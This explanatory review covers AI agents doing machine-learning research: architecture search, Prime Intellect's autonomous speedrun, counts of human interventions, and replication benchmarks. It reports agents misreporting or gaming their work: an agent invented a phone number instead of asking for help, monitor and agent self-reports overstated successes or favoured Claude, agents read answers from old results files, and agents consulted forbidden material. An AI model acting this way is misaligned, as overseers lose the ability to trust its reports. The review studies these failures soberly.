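The agent's first change was to add a feedforward layer, a small network that processes each token on its own, to every attention block. This change alone raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.67% to 91.08%, which is 79.5% of the whole gain. Standard transformers have had this layer since 2017, but the starting network lacked it, so the size of the gain mostly reflects a weak starting point.

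This change was the largest architectural improvement in the project, but the log lists it as a configuration edit, which means the researchers' code already offered the layer as an option. Whether a change counts as design or tuning can therefore depend on what the programmer made adjustable.

Twelve more experiments took accuracy to 94.11%. Accuracy then plateaued for 29 experiments, of which only six succeeded, adding 0.99 points in total. The agent kept proposing plausible variations without detecting that this kind of change no longer helped much. Some accepted gains were too small to mean much. One was 0.01 points, equivalent to a single image in CIFAR-10's standard test set of 10,000, and the researchers did not rerun every accepted change with other seeds.

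Safdar and Saadeldin ended the plateau by letting the agent search papers and code repositories, allowing it to change the network's code, and requiring it to base its proposals on published work. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% (2 of 42) to 76% (16 of 21). Accuracy rose by another 1.49 points in 21 experiments, more than the previous 29 had added. The best single change was attaching an extra classifier partway through the network during training, which added 0.60 points.

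They conclude that what an agent is allowed to do matters more than how capable it is. The jump in code changes is consistent with this, since the model stayed the same. But access to papers, permission and instructions all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which of them mattered. The 5% figure is also weak evidence of the agent's own preferences, because its brief did not explicitly permit code-level changes at that point.

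On CIFAR-100, edits to existing settings produced 1.37 of the 2.03 points gained, even though 20 of the 31 experiments in the log changed code. Two training settings alone produced more than half of the total gain.

The agent took most of its new mechanisms from papers on other networks and adapted them to channel attention. Safdar and Saadeldin compare it to a well-read research assistant and don't credit it with inventing mechanisms. It did depart from the usual transformer design, which runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side. The agent tried multiple heads twice, found that a single head worked better for channels, and gave a sensible explanation. The researchers point out that earlier work on channel attention had reached the same conclusion, which the model may have seen in training.

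On ImageNet, the researchers required bold structural ideas, and all the proposals changed the architecture. Only two succeeded, adding a total of 0.26 points. The better one compressed the attention calculation with a method from Linformer, a 2020 design. It also enlarged the network from 22.15 to 26.57 million weights, which could explain the small gain. The researchers stopped there and did not give the new network the full training run its predecessor had received.

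### Why keeping only improvements favours small changes

The keep-or-restore rule probably held back the bolder ideas. An agent that follows it gets stuck when no single change helps, even if two changes together would.

Suppose a new attention layer would add half a point of accuracy, but only with a lower learning rate. The agent adds the layer, sees accuracy fall and removes it. Later it lowers the learning rate with the old layer, sees accuracy fall again and restores the old value. It never tests the two changes together. Testing one change at a time hurts new architectures more than small adjustments, because the agent has run dozens of experiments to fit the other settings to the old architecture.

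The rule doesn't explain everything that Safdar and Saadeldin saw. After a bold idea failed, the agent made only cautious proposals for several turns, although it could have tried another bold one. Late in the ImageNet stage, it wrote in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on its Linformer block. Five such variations failed in a row. Since the researchers never ran the agent under a different rule, their account of how much the rule and the model each contributed to this behavior is an informed guess.

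They suggest keeping several architectures in development at once and reserving some experiments for untried mechanisms. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) describes a somewhat similar system, which keeps a family tree of architectures and chooses which branch to extend next, so it can return to an older design.

A greedy search also carries old decisions into places where they no longer hold. Three training settings reversed when the project moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100:

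| Technique | Effect on CIFAR-10 | Effect on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup, which blends pairs of training images | Removing it gained 0.68 points | Restoring a mild form gained 0.77 |
| Label smoothing, which makes the target answers less certain | Removing it gained 0.13 | Restoring it gained 0.30 |
| Drop path, which randomly skips layers in training | Removing it gained 0.46 | Removing it cost 0.60 |

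The agent rechecked these settings only after the researchers told it to retune at the new scale. Karpathy's 20 changes, by contrast, still helped when the model doubled in depth. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, the data and number of classes changed along with network size, so size may not have caused the reversals.

All of this comes from one run of one agent on one problem. Another run of the same agent might have found a different network or left the plateau sooner. No human researcher worked on the same problem with the same budget, so the project can't show whether a person would have been bolder.

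### Ten thousand experiments from a menu

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on a much larger set of experiments. For 27 days, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ways to detect collisions in dashcam videos, and up to 16 H100s ran 10,469 experiments. Li may have an interest in the result, because Li's email address contains the name of Orze, the software that managed the runs.

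Each system had two main parts. A large pretrained network, the backbone, turned video frames into numbers, and a smaller network, the encoder, learned to interpret the sequence. Li grouped the experiments by their combination of backbone and encoder, and used analysis of variance to ask how much of the variation in scores lay between the groups:

η² = variation between group averages ÷ total variation

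Both quantities are sums of squared differences. η² would be 1 if all experiments with the same backbone and encoder scored the same, and 0 if each such group of experiments had the same average score. Li found 0.94 and concluded that architecture explains 94% of the variation in performance and other settings only 6%. Li argues from this that the agents really do search architectures.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the calculation measures how much the choice of architecture affects the score, whoever makes the choice. In Li's second test, on another collision dataset, architecture explained 75% of the variation even though the 31 configurations came from random search, with no agent involved.

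The agents also chose most of their parts from a list written by people. It had six backbones, five encoders and four ways of combining the encoder's outputs, which gives 120 architectures. Li describes the winning pair, a video backbone called V-JEPA 2 and an encoder called Zipformer, as one that no human had proposed. It is a new combination of published parts, which conventional architecture search could also find. Some of the variety came from the prompts, which required each batch to include at least one idea without the leading backbone and one without the leading encoder. The agents went beyond the list once, when they joined the outputs of three backbones, and the best version of that idea ranked tenth.

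The 94% is unreliable even as a measure of how much architecture matters. It is based on 838 experiments, because most of the others came before the final bug fix or had records that Li could not fully read. The groups also had very different sizes, and when Li took ten experiments from each, the share fell to 50%. Among experiments with the winning backbone, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%. The agents' most important decision in this video task was thus to pick the only backbone made for video.

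Li's comparison with random search is more relevant. After 50 experiments, the agents reached an average precision (a detection score with a maximum of 1) of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random choices from the same options. But Li started counting the agents' experiments after the last bug fix, when the agents had already seen thousands of results, while random search started from nothing. Li tested TPE only on configurations that the agents had already generated, so that test can't be used to answer the AutoML critics. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the 0.9245 that Li gives as the best result of the whole campaign.

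Four bugs had distorted the earlier experiments. One contaminated the test data for 8,730 experiments. Two others made the program ignore choices that the agents thought they were testing, including one part of the architecture. The best score rose from 0.8478 to 0.9245 as people fixed the bugs. The agents had repaired many crashes by themselves, but these bugs caused no crashes, and the agents kept drawing lessons from comparisons between settings that had no effect.

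### Agents that write new architectures

Systems in which agents write new mechanisms as code are stronger evidence that agents design architectures. The first to attract wide attention was ASI-ARCH, in July 2025, which searched for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, which makes computation grow only in proportion to the length.

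Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, report that ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments and discovered 105 state-of-the-art architectures. Its best design improved on DeltaNet, an earlier form of linear attention, by nearly three times as much as Mamba2, a well-known human design, did. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes a later search on the same problem, puts Mamba2's advantage over DeltaNet at 0.34 points, which would make ASI-ARCH's gain only about one point. The count of 105 is hard to interpret because designs from one evolving family can share most of their parts.

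The paper first appeared as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a reference to the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. The revised version has a plainer title. When Jimmc414 posted the paper to Hacker News, a commenter replied that other people would have made the comparison to AlphaGo if the work had deserved it. Another reader asked whether choosing among so many designs by their test scores would favour those that happened to suit the test.

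A search from October 2026 provides better evidence with far fewer attempts. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a team of agents evaluated 63 candidates and found a design called Context-First DeltaNet. It builds on GDN2, an existing linear-attention design whose running summary is a matrix *M*. For each token, the network uses a key *k* to predict a value. The agents added a vector *c* that is the same for every key, so that in simplified form:

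predicted value = *c* + *Mk*

When the prediction is wrong, the network first corrects the vector *c*, then adjusts the matrix *M* to fit the remaining error. As a result, *c* stores what all the keys have in common, and *M* only has to store the differences.

The new design beat GDN2 and two other baselines in the search. It remained effective when the researchers trained it and the baselines at about 1.3 billion parameters, a much more demanding test than five-minute runs of a tiny model. A conventional architecture search could have found the design only if someone had listed the extra vector and the order of the two corrections as options.

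## How much did people step in during autonomous runs?

The agents described so far chose most of their own experiments, but people also restarted them, corrected them and sometimes told them where to look. In Prime Intellect's speedrun project of May 2026, which has "autonomous" in its title, staff intervened about 100 times over two weeks. Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 worked on the optimizer track of the nanoGPT speedrun, where the fewest training steps win. They used about 14,000 hours on otherwise idle H200 GPUs. Claude finished at 2,930 steps and Codex at 2,950, both better than the human record of 2,990.

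### Four versions of the harness

The staff stopped the agents several times and restarted them with different instructions and more material to build on. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the project's public archive, lists 10,428 training runs by agent and version.

| Version | What the agents started from | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | The standard recipe, which needs 3,500 steps | 605 runs, 3,100 steps | 2,165 runs, 3,205 steps |
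| Novelty | The same task, but only new ideas allowed | 81 runs, no improvement | 254 runs, no improvement |
| v2 | The results and ideas of the first two versions | 459 runs, 3,040 steps | 2,729 runs, 3,037 steps |
| v3 | The v2 results and the latest public entries | 1,059 runs, 2,930 steps | 3,076 runs, 2,950 steps |

Late in v1, each agent wrote notes for the other on its most promising directions. Codex had reached 3,296 steps by then, and it reached 3,205 after the exchange. The best public entry at the start of the project was 3,225, so Codex had not matched it before receiving Claude's notes. This is hard to reconcile with Prime Intellect's statement that both agents set new records in every session.

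In the novelty version, each idea had to pass a check that it was not a known method or a change of settings. The agents wrote up many ideas but could not make any of them work. In *the era of (auto) research*, a talk about the project, Bakouch (2026) admitted expecting some wild new optimizers. The agents instead combined methods from different papers and made small improvements to them. Only 3% of all the runs were in the novelty version, so the agents had far less chance to succeed there than in the other versions. But Prime Intellect's later comparison of 18 models didn't produce a fundamentally new method either.

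### What the staff did

Most of the 100 or so interventions were check-ins to see what an agent was working on. The staff also stepped in when an agent broke the speedrun's rules, spent too long on one method or needed a restart. Prime Intellect doesn't give a count for each type. The total could be far below 100 if it included only interventions that changed what an agent did.

Prime Intellect reports that one early correction mattered a lot. The agents behaved as if they only had to beat 3,500 steps, so staff told them to keep improving on each new record. The original instructions included this, but neither agent had acted on it.

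Claude's main problem was that it kept stopping. In v1 it lost about 22 hours this way, although its instructions were to start a research subagent (a second copy of the model with its own task) when it ran out of ideas. According to the log, Claude declared its work finished four times between hours 43 and 45 and resumed within minutes each time. Two hours later it declared itself "exhausted" and sat idle for two and a half hours, until someone typed "let's keep the loop running". Bakouch remembers Claude stopping every nine or ten hours and being idle for a third of the time.

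Codex almost never stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. It made nearly four times as many runs as Claude over the whole project and finished 20 steps behind. In v2 the two agents ended almost level, though Codex had used six times as many runs. The run counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because Codex often ended runs early, sometimes before the learning rate had come down, so those runs didn't show the recipe's final quality.

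Codex needed fewer restarts and less prompting to keep working, but the number of restarts is an incomplete measure of autonomy. The staff also had to intervene when an agent fixated on one method, and uninterrupted work is of little use if a person has to notice that it isn't making progress.

### Methods that people published during the run

People kept posting better methods to the speedrun while the agents worked. Many of them modify Muon, the track's standard optimizer. The gradient for a matrix of weights can be split into directions, some much stronger than others. Muon makes them all about equally strong before it updates the weights. On 4 May, Nilin (2026), in *Contra-Muon and Soft-Muon*, described a method that goes further by subtracting part of the original gradient:

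update = (1 + *c*) × Muon's update − *c* × scaled gradient

If *c* is 1, the strongest direction keeps a strength of 1 and the weakest ones rise to nearly 2. Nilin set a speedrun record with this method, Contra-Muon, and later reached 3,030 steps by starting with it and switching to a related method during training.

Claude found Contra-Muon only because it had stopped running. When staff relaunched it, it downloaded the newest public entries, including Nilin's Contra-Muon entry. The person who restarted Claude contributed no ideas, but Prime Intellect concedes that the restart gave Claude an unfair advantage, because neither agent reliably checked for new entries once it was running. Claude used Contra-Muon in its 3,100-step recipe in v1 and in its final recipe.

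People had overtaken both agents by the end of v2. A day or two before publishing its results, Prime Intellect restarted the agents with the latest human entries and told them to improve on those entries. Claude's best result then improved by 110 steps, from 3,040 to 2,930. The human record was already 2,990, so 50 of those steps came from people's work.

About 20 of the remaining 60, roughly a third of Claude's lead over the human record, came from pruning, which means removing each part of a recipe in turn to see whether it still helps. An especially thorough round on Claude's last recipe removed several parts that were making it worse. The agents rarely tried pruning unprompted, and Keller Jordan, who created the speedrun, had reminded the team to do it.

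Building on other people's work affects how an agent compares with people, though it doesn't make the agent less autonomous, since human contestants do the same. Claude improved a mostly human recipe by 2%, which is a real achievement, but Claude and the human contestants were not searching independently.

### An agent that watches the agents

Prime Intellect later handed the check-ins to a monitoring agent, also a Claude model, which reported on both competitors. It once listed Claude's best result as 2,950 steps and Codex's as 3,027, but Codex had a statistically valid result at 2,949. When the staff pointed to that run, the monitor replied that Codex had not yet committed it, meaning saved it to the project's version history. Nobody had told the monitor to leave out uncommitted runs, and it had included some of Claude's in the same answer.

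Claude made a similar mistake when it analysed the novelty version. It wrongly claimed that Codex had never repeated a result with different seeds, because it had searched for the wrong file names. Prime Intellect suspects that Claude overrates its own work, but warns that this is mostly an impression. Both errors favoured Claude, but carelessness could also explain them, and nobody tried a Codex monitor for comparison.

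A monitor like this lowers the number of human interventions, but someone still has to check the monitor. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of self-improving robots, similarly notes that people may take control less often while spending more time on audits and approvals. It recommends recording these roles separately.

### Comparing the records

Few projects publish a full list of what people did during a run, but *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) does. The researchers asked Claude Code to improve a tool that works out the hidden rule another model follows. Over 25.5 hours and 78 experiments, the tool's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.4%. The researchers sorted their 22 messages and code changes by type.

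*MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents that improve recommendation models while engineers steer them by editing files that the agents read. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Building an app is not research, but they separated the agent's own failures from other obstacles with unusual care. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), many of whom had worked on the app study, then gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers.

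| Project | Human interventions | Idea or direction | Correction | Restart or repair | More time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | About 100 in two weeks, mostly check-ins | Yes, the latest human entries | Yes, on rules and goals | Yes, many restarts | Yes, v3 |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | 9 in ten weeks | Yes, a list of five directions | Yes, on how to wait for jobs and use the log | No restarts; one repair to the instructions | No |
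| Zhong and colleagues | 22 in 25.5 hours, 15 of them for set-up and process | Three nudges, one naming a method | Yes, on which inputs it could use | Four restarts, plus faster test code | No |
| Zhang | One every 3–5 days for over 30 days | Yes, mostly major changes of direction | Not itemised | Not itemised | Not itemised |
| *MLE Agents* | Examples, no total | Yes, specific model types | Yes, of the metric itself | No | No |
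| Kapoor and colleagues | 5 in ten days | No | A prompt about missing login details | Yes, after a crash | No |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 3 in projects of six days | No | A request for clearer writing | Yes, a software bug | Yes, 24 hours |

The totals aren't comparable because each team counted differently. Zhong and colleagues counted starting the session and logging in as interventions. Safdar and Saadeldin counted writing the first instructions and ending the project. Kirgis and colleagues counted three interventions, excluding providing passwords and setting up the code repository. The rates range from almost one an hour to about one every eight days, partly because the teams chose to record different things.

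Counting only the times a person stopped the agent would understate how much people stepped in. In the recommendation project, that count would be zero, because no intervention paused the work. Yet the engineers suggested model types, listed failed approaches for the agent to avoid, and directed it to new architectures after it failed eight times in a row to tune the optimizer. They also changed the metric, because it gave credit for clicks that any model could predict.

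### Which interventions weaken the claim?

Correcting an agent's goal or metric weakens a claim of autonomy more than other kinds of help do. If the engineers had not corrected the recommendation agent, it could have kept reporting gains that were worth little. An agent that needs this kind of help can run experiments alone, but a person needs to check its results before anyone relies on them.

When a person suggests a direction, it weakens the claim that the agent had the ideas. Zhang's agent chose learning rates and other settings by itself for weeks, but a person made the larger decision of when to switch to another family of architectures.

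Vaguer encouragement is harder to judge. After 21 experiments with little progress, Zhong and colleagues told their agent to "try more radical approaches". It responded with a new method that generated candidate rules from the data, and this was the first version to beat the best existing tool. The researchers correctly stress that they never suggested the method, but it was they, not the agent, who noticed that the search was stuck, which is part of a researcher's job. Nearly seven hours later they asked for "ground-breaking ideas", and the agent spent four and a half hours on approaches that all made the tool worse.

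Zhong and colleagues classify the agent's permission to edit some shared program files as process management, but without it the agent could not have made at least two of the improvements that they count as breakthroughs.

A simple restart is weak evidence about the quality of an agent's research. Prime Intellect later automated restarts in its harness, so they evidently require no human judgement. But a restart by a person does count against a claim that an agent worked unattended for two weeks. A restart also matters more when the agent resumes with newer information than it had before, as happened with Contra-Muon.

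Giving an agent extra time leaves the decisions to the agent, but it can bias the results if people extend only the runs that look promising. A negative result is more convincing when the agent had extra help. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents another day and a chance to rewrite, and the expert reviewers still rejected both papers.

### The research manager's defence

Defenders of these projects can reply that human researchers have managers too. A manager picks the problem, buys the equipment, has it repaired and asks how things are going, and people still say the researcher did the work.

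In discussing its 16 interventions, *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent system for materials science, separates one-time repairs to the tools from steering the goal of a particular run. A repair can keep working after the person has left. In one case, a simulation kept restarting from a damaged file and failing, and the fix became a permanent rule for resuming jobs. The example also shows how credit can get confused, because the paper first says that the system found the cause and then calls it a human diagnosis.

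Another reason to intervene, according to Kapoor and colleagues, is that some obstacles have nothing to do with the ability being tested. If Apple requires a person to approve a login, an agent that can't log in may still be able to build an app. They recommend that people help with such obstacles and record when, why and how they did. They judged that four of their five interventions dealt with such obstacles and that only the missing login details were the agent's fault. They acknowledge that classifying the crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgement call.

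The defence works for choosing a problem and repairing equipment, but it is much weaker for noticing that a search is stuck, that a metric rewards the wrong thing or that a recipe contains useless parts. A manager who did all of that would usually be a co-author. Prime Intellect's staff did some of each, so it is fair to say that the agents set a record with human supervision, but not that they did it alone.

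A low count of interventions isn't always a good sign, either. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. When it reached the phone number field on Apple's form, the agent made up a number instead of asking the researchers for one. They found this only when they read the logs, and they suspect their instructions encouraged it.

None of these records show how much a given intervention contributed, because nobody knows what the agent would have done without it. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) proposes intervening at random points during a run and comparing what follows with what happens at similar points without intervention. This needs many interventions, so it would not suit a project with only nine. Claude's frequent stops would have given Prime Intellect a good opportunity to try it. Prime Intellect could have restarted Claude sometimes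 with the newest human entries and sometimes without them, and measured how much of its progress depended on other people's ideas.

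## Can agents replicate published machine-learning papers?

Replication avoids one difficulty of the projects described so far, because the paper already gives the number the agent should reach. But researchers use "replication" for four different tasks, some much harder than others.

| Task | What the agent gets | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Running the authors' code | The paper, code and data, sometimes trained weights | It can install old software, fix what is broken and find the right output |
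| Filling in missing code | The paper and the authors' code with parts removed | It can turn a description into code that fits a working program |
| Rebuilding the method | The paper and public data | It can work out details that the paper leaves open, and plan and run whole experiments |
| Testing the claim | Whatever the authors released, and freedom to design new tests | It can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion |

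The best agents can now run the code of well-prepared papers almost every time. Agents have done less well on the other tasks, but much of that evidence comes from older or weaker models.

### Running the authors' code

CORE-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, uses 90 papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. In its hardest version, the agent gets a paper's code, data and a README file, but no instructions for installing or running the program. It has to get the code running and answer questions about the output.

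The best agents scored about 20% on CORE-Bench when its developers built it. In December 2025 the developers declared it solved, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in their own harness, but it scored 78% when Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code. Correcting grading errors raised this to 95%. In some tasks, for example, the developers' own trial runs had all given exactly the same number, so the grading program rejected answers that differed only by rounding.

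The test also let agents take shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an old results file instead of running the code. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found 20 tasks where this kind of shortcut was possible. They repaired or removed the faulty tasks, added new ones and tested agents again. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in the new set, and several GPT agents missed only one. Results still depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks in the developers' old harness and 95% in Codex.

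These scores apply to papers with unusually good code. The developers took the papers from a platform for runnable research code and kept only those whose code ran in under 45 minutes. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this selection as biased towards projects that are already reproducible.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, chose 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, including some with no released code. For each paper, they picked one target result from the reported experiment that supported the main claim and needed the least compute. One target was 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images. The agent got the paper, any materials released with it and a generous allowance of GPU time. It had to reach the target, within a set tolerance, in an experiment it ran itself.

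| What the authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

The 41% is far below the latest CORE-Bench scores, probably because the papers were less tidy and the models weaker. Salunkhe and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2, and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. The strongest agents of 2026 might have done much better.

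Some of the failures may not be the agents' fault. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand, so seed noise or different hardware could explain some of these results. In another 38 runs, the agent measured the wrong thing, such as the wrong set of released weights. For seven papers, the released files gave a different setting from the paper, which could mislead a person too.

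People also often fail to replicate published papers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, researchers tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI studies, using the original materials where they could get them. They fully reproduced six and partly reproduced five.

### Filling in missing code

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoExperiment, a test built from the code of four papers. The researchers selected 85 functions (blocks of code that each do one job) and removed one or more at a time. The agent could read the paper with all numerical results deleted, and had to write the missing functions and run the experiments. It passed if every result came within 5% of what the original code produced.

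Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the test, passed 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models almost never passed. Most of this drop can be explained by the agent having to get more functions right. If an agent has a 36.5% chance of getting each function right, it will get two unrelated functions right about 13% of the time (0.365² ≈ 0.13).

In the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, the code works but is out of date. Zhao and colleagues turned the history of the nanoGPT speedrun into 19 tasks. In each task the agent started from one record's training script and tried to match the next record. It got either no hint or a description of the improvement, as pseudocode, plain text or a short paper. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovered:

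share recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) ÷ (old record's time − new record's time)

If people had cut the time from 300 seconds to 240, an agent that cut it to 270 would score 0.5 for recovering half of the speedup. Without hints, all four models averaged 0.2 or less. With hints they did better, but still recovered less than half of the speedup.

Those scores came from models from the first half of 2025, with 20 attempts per task. A year later, Prime Intellect's agents beat a human speedrun record, though with far more runs and some human help. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do with this code today.

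### Rebuilding the method from the paper

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, another leading conference, without looking at the original code. Each agent had to write all the code and a script to run it. The team then ran the script on a clean machine, which made it easier to tell real results from numbers the agent had typed in.

Starace and colleagues worked with the papers' authors to break the papers down into 8,316 small requirements, arranged in a tree for each paper. Each requirement is graded pass or fail on one of three criteria: whether the right code exists, whether it ran, or whether the result matches the paper. The score at each higher level is the weighted average of the scores below it.

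Suppose a paper proposes a way to shrink a network and compares it with an older method. The new method might have a weight of 2 and the comparison a weight of 1.

| Requirement | Weight within its branch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New method: code written | 1 | Pass |
| New method: experiment ran | 1 | Pass |
| New method: accuracy matches the paper | 2 | Fail |
| Comparison: code written | 1 | Pass |
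| Comparison: experiment ran | 1 | Fail |
| Comparison: difference matches the paper | 1 | Fail |

The new method scores 2 ÷ 4 = 50% and the comparison 1 ÷ 3 = 33%. The total is (2 × 50% + 1 × 33%) ÷ 3 = 44%. The agent gets 44% without reproducing any results, so a PaperBench score measures how much of the work the agent completed, not how many findings it confirmed. In RECLAIM, the same attempt would not count as a reproduction.

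In the main comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Most models stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. When the team removed the option to stop and changed the prompts, o1's score rose to 24.4% but Claude's fell to 16.1%.

Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, they scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because their score is based on the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1's is an average over repeated runs.

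Those models are now several generations old. RECLAIM tested the same skill more recently with its 33 papers without code, and its four agents succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts, or 10%. Their most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In the successful attempts, the agent usually checked a component this way before spending GPU time on it. Lack of GPU time was rarely the problem, since unsuccessful attempts in all three groups used 29% of their allowance on average. Salunkhe and colleagues mention an earlier human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without the authors' code. Those were different papers, so the two success rates are only roughly comparable.

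In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent did much better, matching all 158 of its targets across twelve runs on four papers. But the agent itself turned the papers' claims into targets, and it divided the same paper differently in repeated runs. Its perfect score therefore partly reflects what it chose to check.

### Testing whether the claim is true

An agent can reproduce a paper's reported numbers exactly even if the conclusion is wrong, for instance because test data leaked into the training set. It can also fail to reproduce them when the conclusion is right. Testing whether a claim is true may therefore require a different experiment from the one in the paper.

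Two projects used agents to try to replicate machine-learning papers on a large scale in summer 2026. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026 β Challenge Guide (for agents)* set the goal of reproducing the major claims of every paper at the conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants and their coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers (12%), verified at least one claim in 51%, and contested or rejected at least one claim in 23%.

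Some of the errors participants found were real, including a flawed theorem, a loss function that differed between paper and code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler added to make texts equally long. Authors confirmed several findings and began corrections. But separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers overturned some supposed falsifications. Many other cases remained unresolved because files were missing or participants had run only small-scale tests.

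Hugging Face gave two points for each claim that a participant fully reproduced or fully falsified, and one point for a small-scale reproduction. Giving full reproductions and full falsifications the same score avoids a bias towards confirming papers, but a participant could still score higher by judging many claims quickly than by testing one thoroughly.

SAI, a company that reviews research, examined the 168 papers that ICML selected for oral presentation, about 0.7% of submissions. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI completed 105 reproductions and could reproduce more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, compares the same eight with the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims.

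Much of this shortfall is weak evidence against the papers. The median share of claims that SAI reproduced rose from 28–30% to 42–50% when it excluded experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed more hardware than it had. SAI may also have a commercial interest in showing that papers need checking. Its most convincing finding, which doesn't depend on how failed runs are judged, is that one paper advertised training only 0.77% of a model's weights, but 6.31% were trained in the released model.

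Agents seem well suited to finding mismatches between papers and their code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 papers with their code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% incorrect or trivial. The review could not show how many discrepancies the agent had missed.

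### Time and cost

The best evidence on whether agents save researchers time comes from a small randomised trial by Nadgir and colleagues. Five members of the team tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person worked on five papers with Codex, running GPT-5.4, and on five without AI.

Working without the agent, Codex, took 2.11 times as long as working with it. Five of the 25 unaided sessions reached the three-hour limit, while none of the 25 Codex sessions did. In 19 of the Codex sessions, the agent did everything after a person had started it. It helped most with installing software and running code. The trial measured speed but not accuracy, because nobody had independently verified the correct answers. The participants also knew which sessions used the agent.

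Costs vary with the amount of computing. The leaderboard page *Claude Code* lists $87 for Opus 4.5's run through CORE-Bench, or about $2 per paper. RECLAIM's runs cost $12 on average, but most failed, so each confirmed reproduction cost $66. In PaperBench, a 12-hour attempt with o1 cost about $400, plus $66 for grading.

机器之心 reports SAI's estimate that fully rerunning a typical ICML oral paper would cost about $8,900 at public cloud prices, and that 17 of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each. Researchers who test agents on replication therefore tend to choose cheap experiments, and agents have had little chance to check claims about very large training runs.

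### Can a language model grade the work?

Grading one PaperBench attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used o3-mini as the grader instead. They compared its grades with human grades on partial replications of five papers and measured an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of o3-mini's passes that humans also passed with the share of human passes that o3-mini also passed. Perfect agreement scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. The team did not test submissions written to fool the grader.

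Salunkhe and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as a grader to trace each reported number to the run that produced it. They needed this check because the agents' own reports were unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successful reproductions, but the grader found 10; DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19, but the grader found 27. Three people then graded all 396 runs that had started, without seeing the grader's scores. Measured against their grades, the grader's F1 for successful reproductions was 0.82.

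The language-model grader confirmed 73 reproductions. If the human graders had also confirmed 73, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that they and the model agreed on about 60, and each accepted about 13 that the other rejected. The overall success rate would be the same, but the human graders would have rejected nearly one in five of the reproductions the model confirmed. Only one person graded each run, so we don't know how often two people would have disagreed. Language-model graders are accurate enough to compare agents whose scores differ widely, but a verdict on a single paper needs a human check.

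### Had the models seen the papers before?

None of these studies measured how much the agents relied on memory. The original code for almost all of PaperBench's papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought that most early-2025 models were unaffected because the papers were recent, but newer models may have learned the code in training, so a higher score today would be harder to interpret. In 10 of 646 runs, agents looked up forbidden material during the test, and the team scored those runs as zero.

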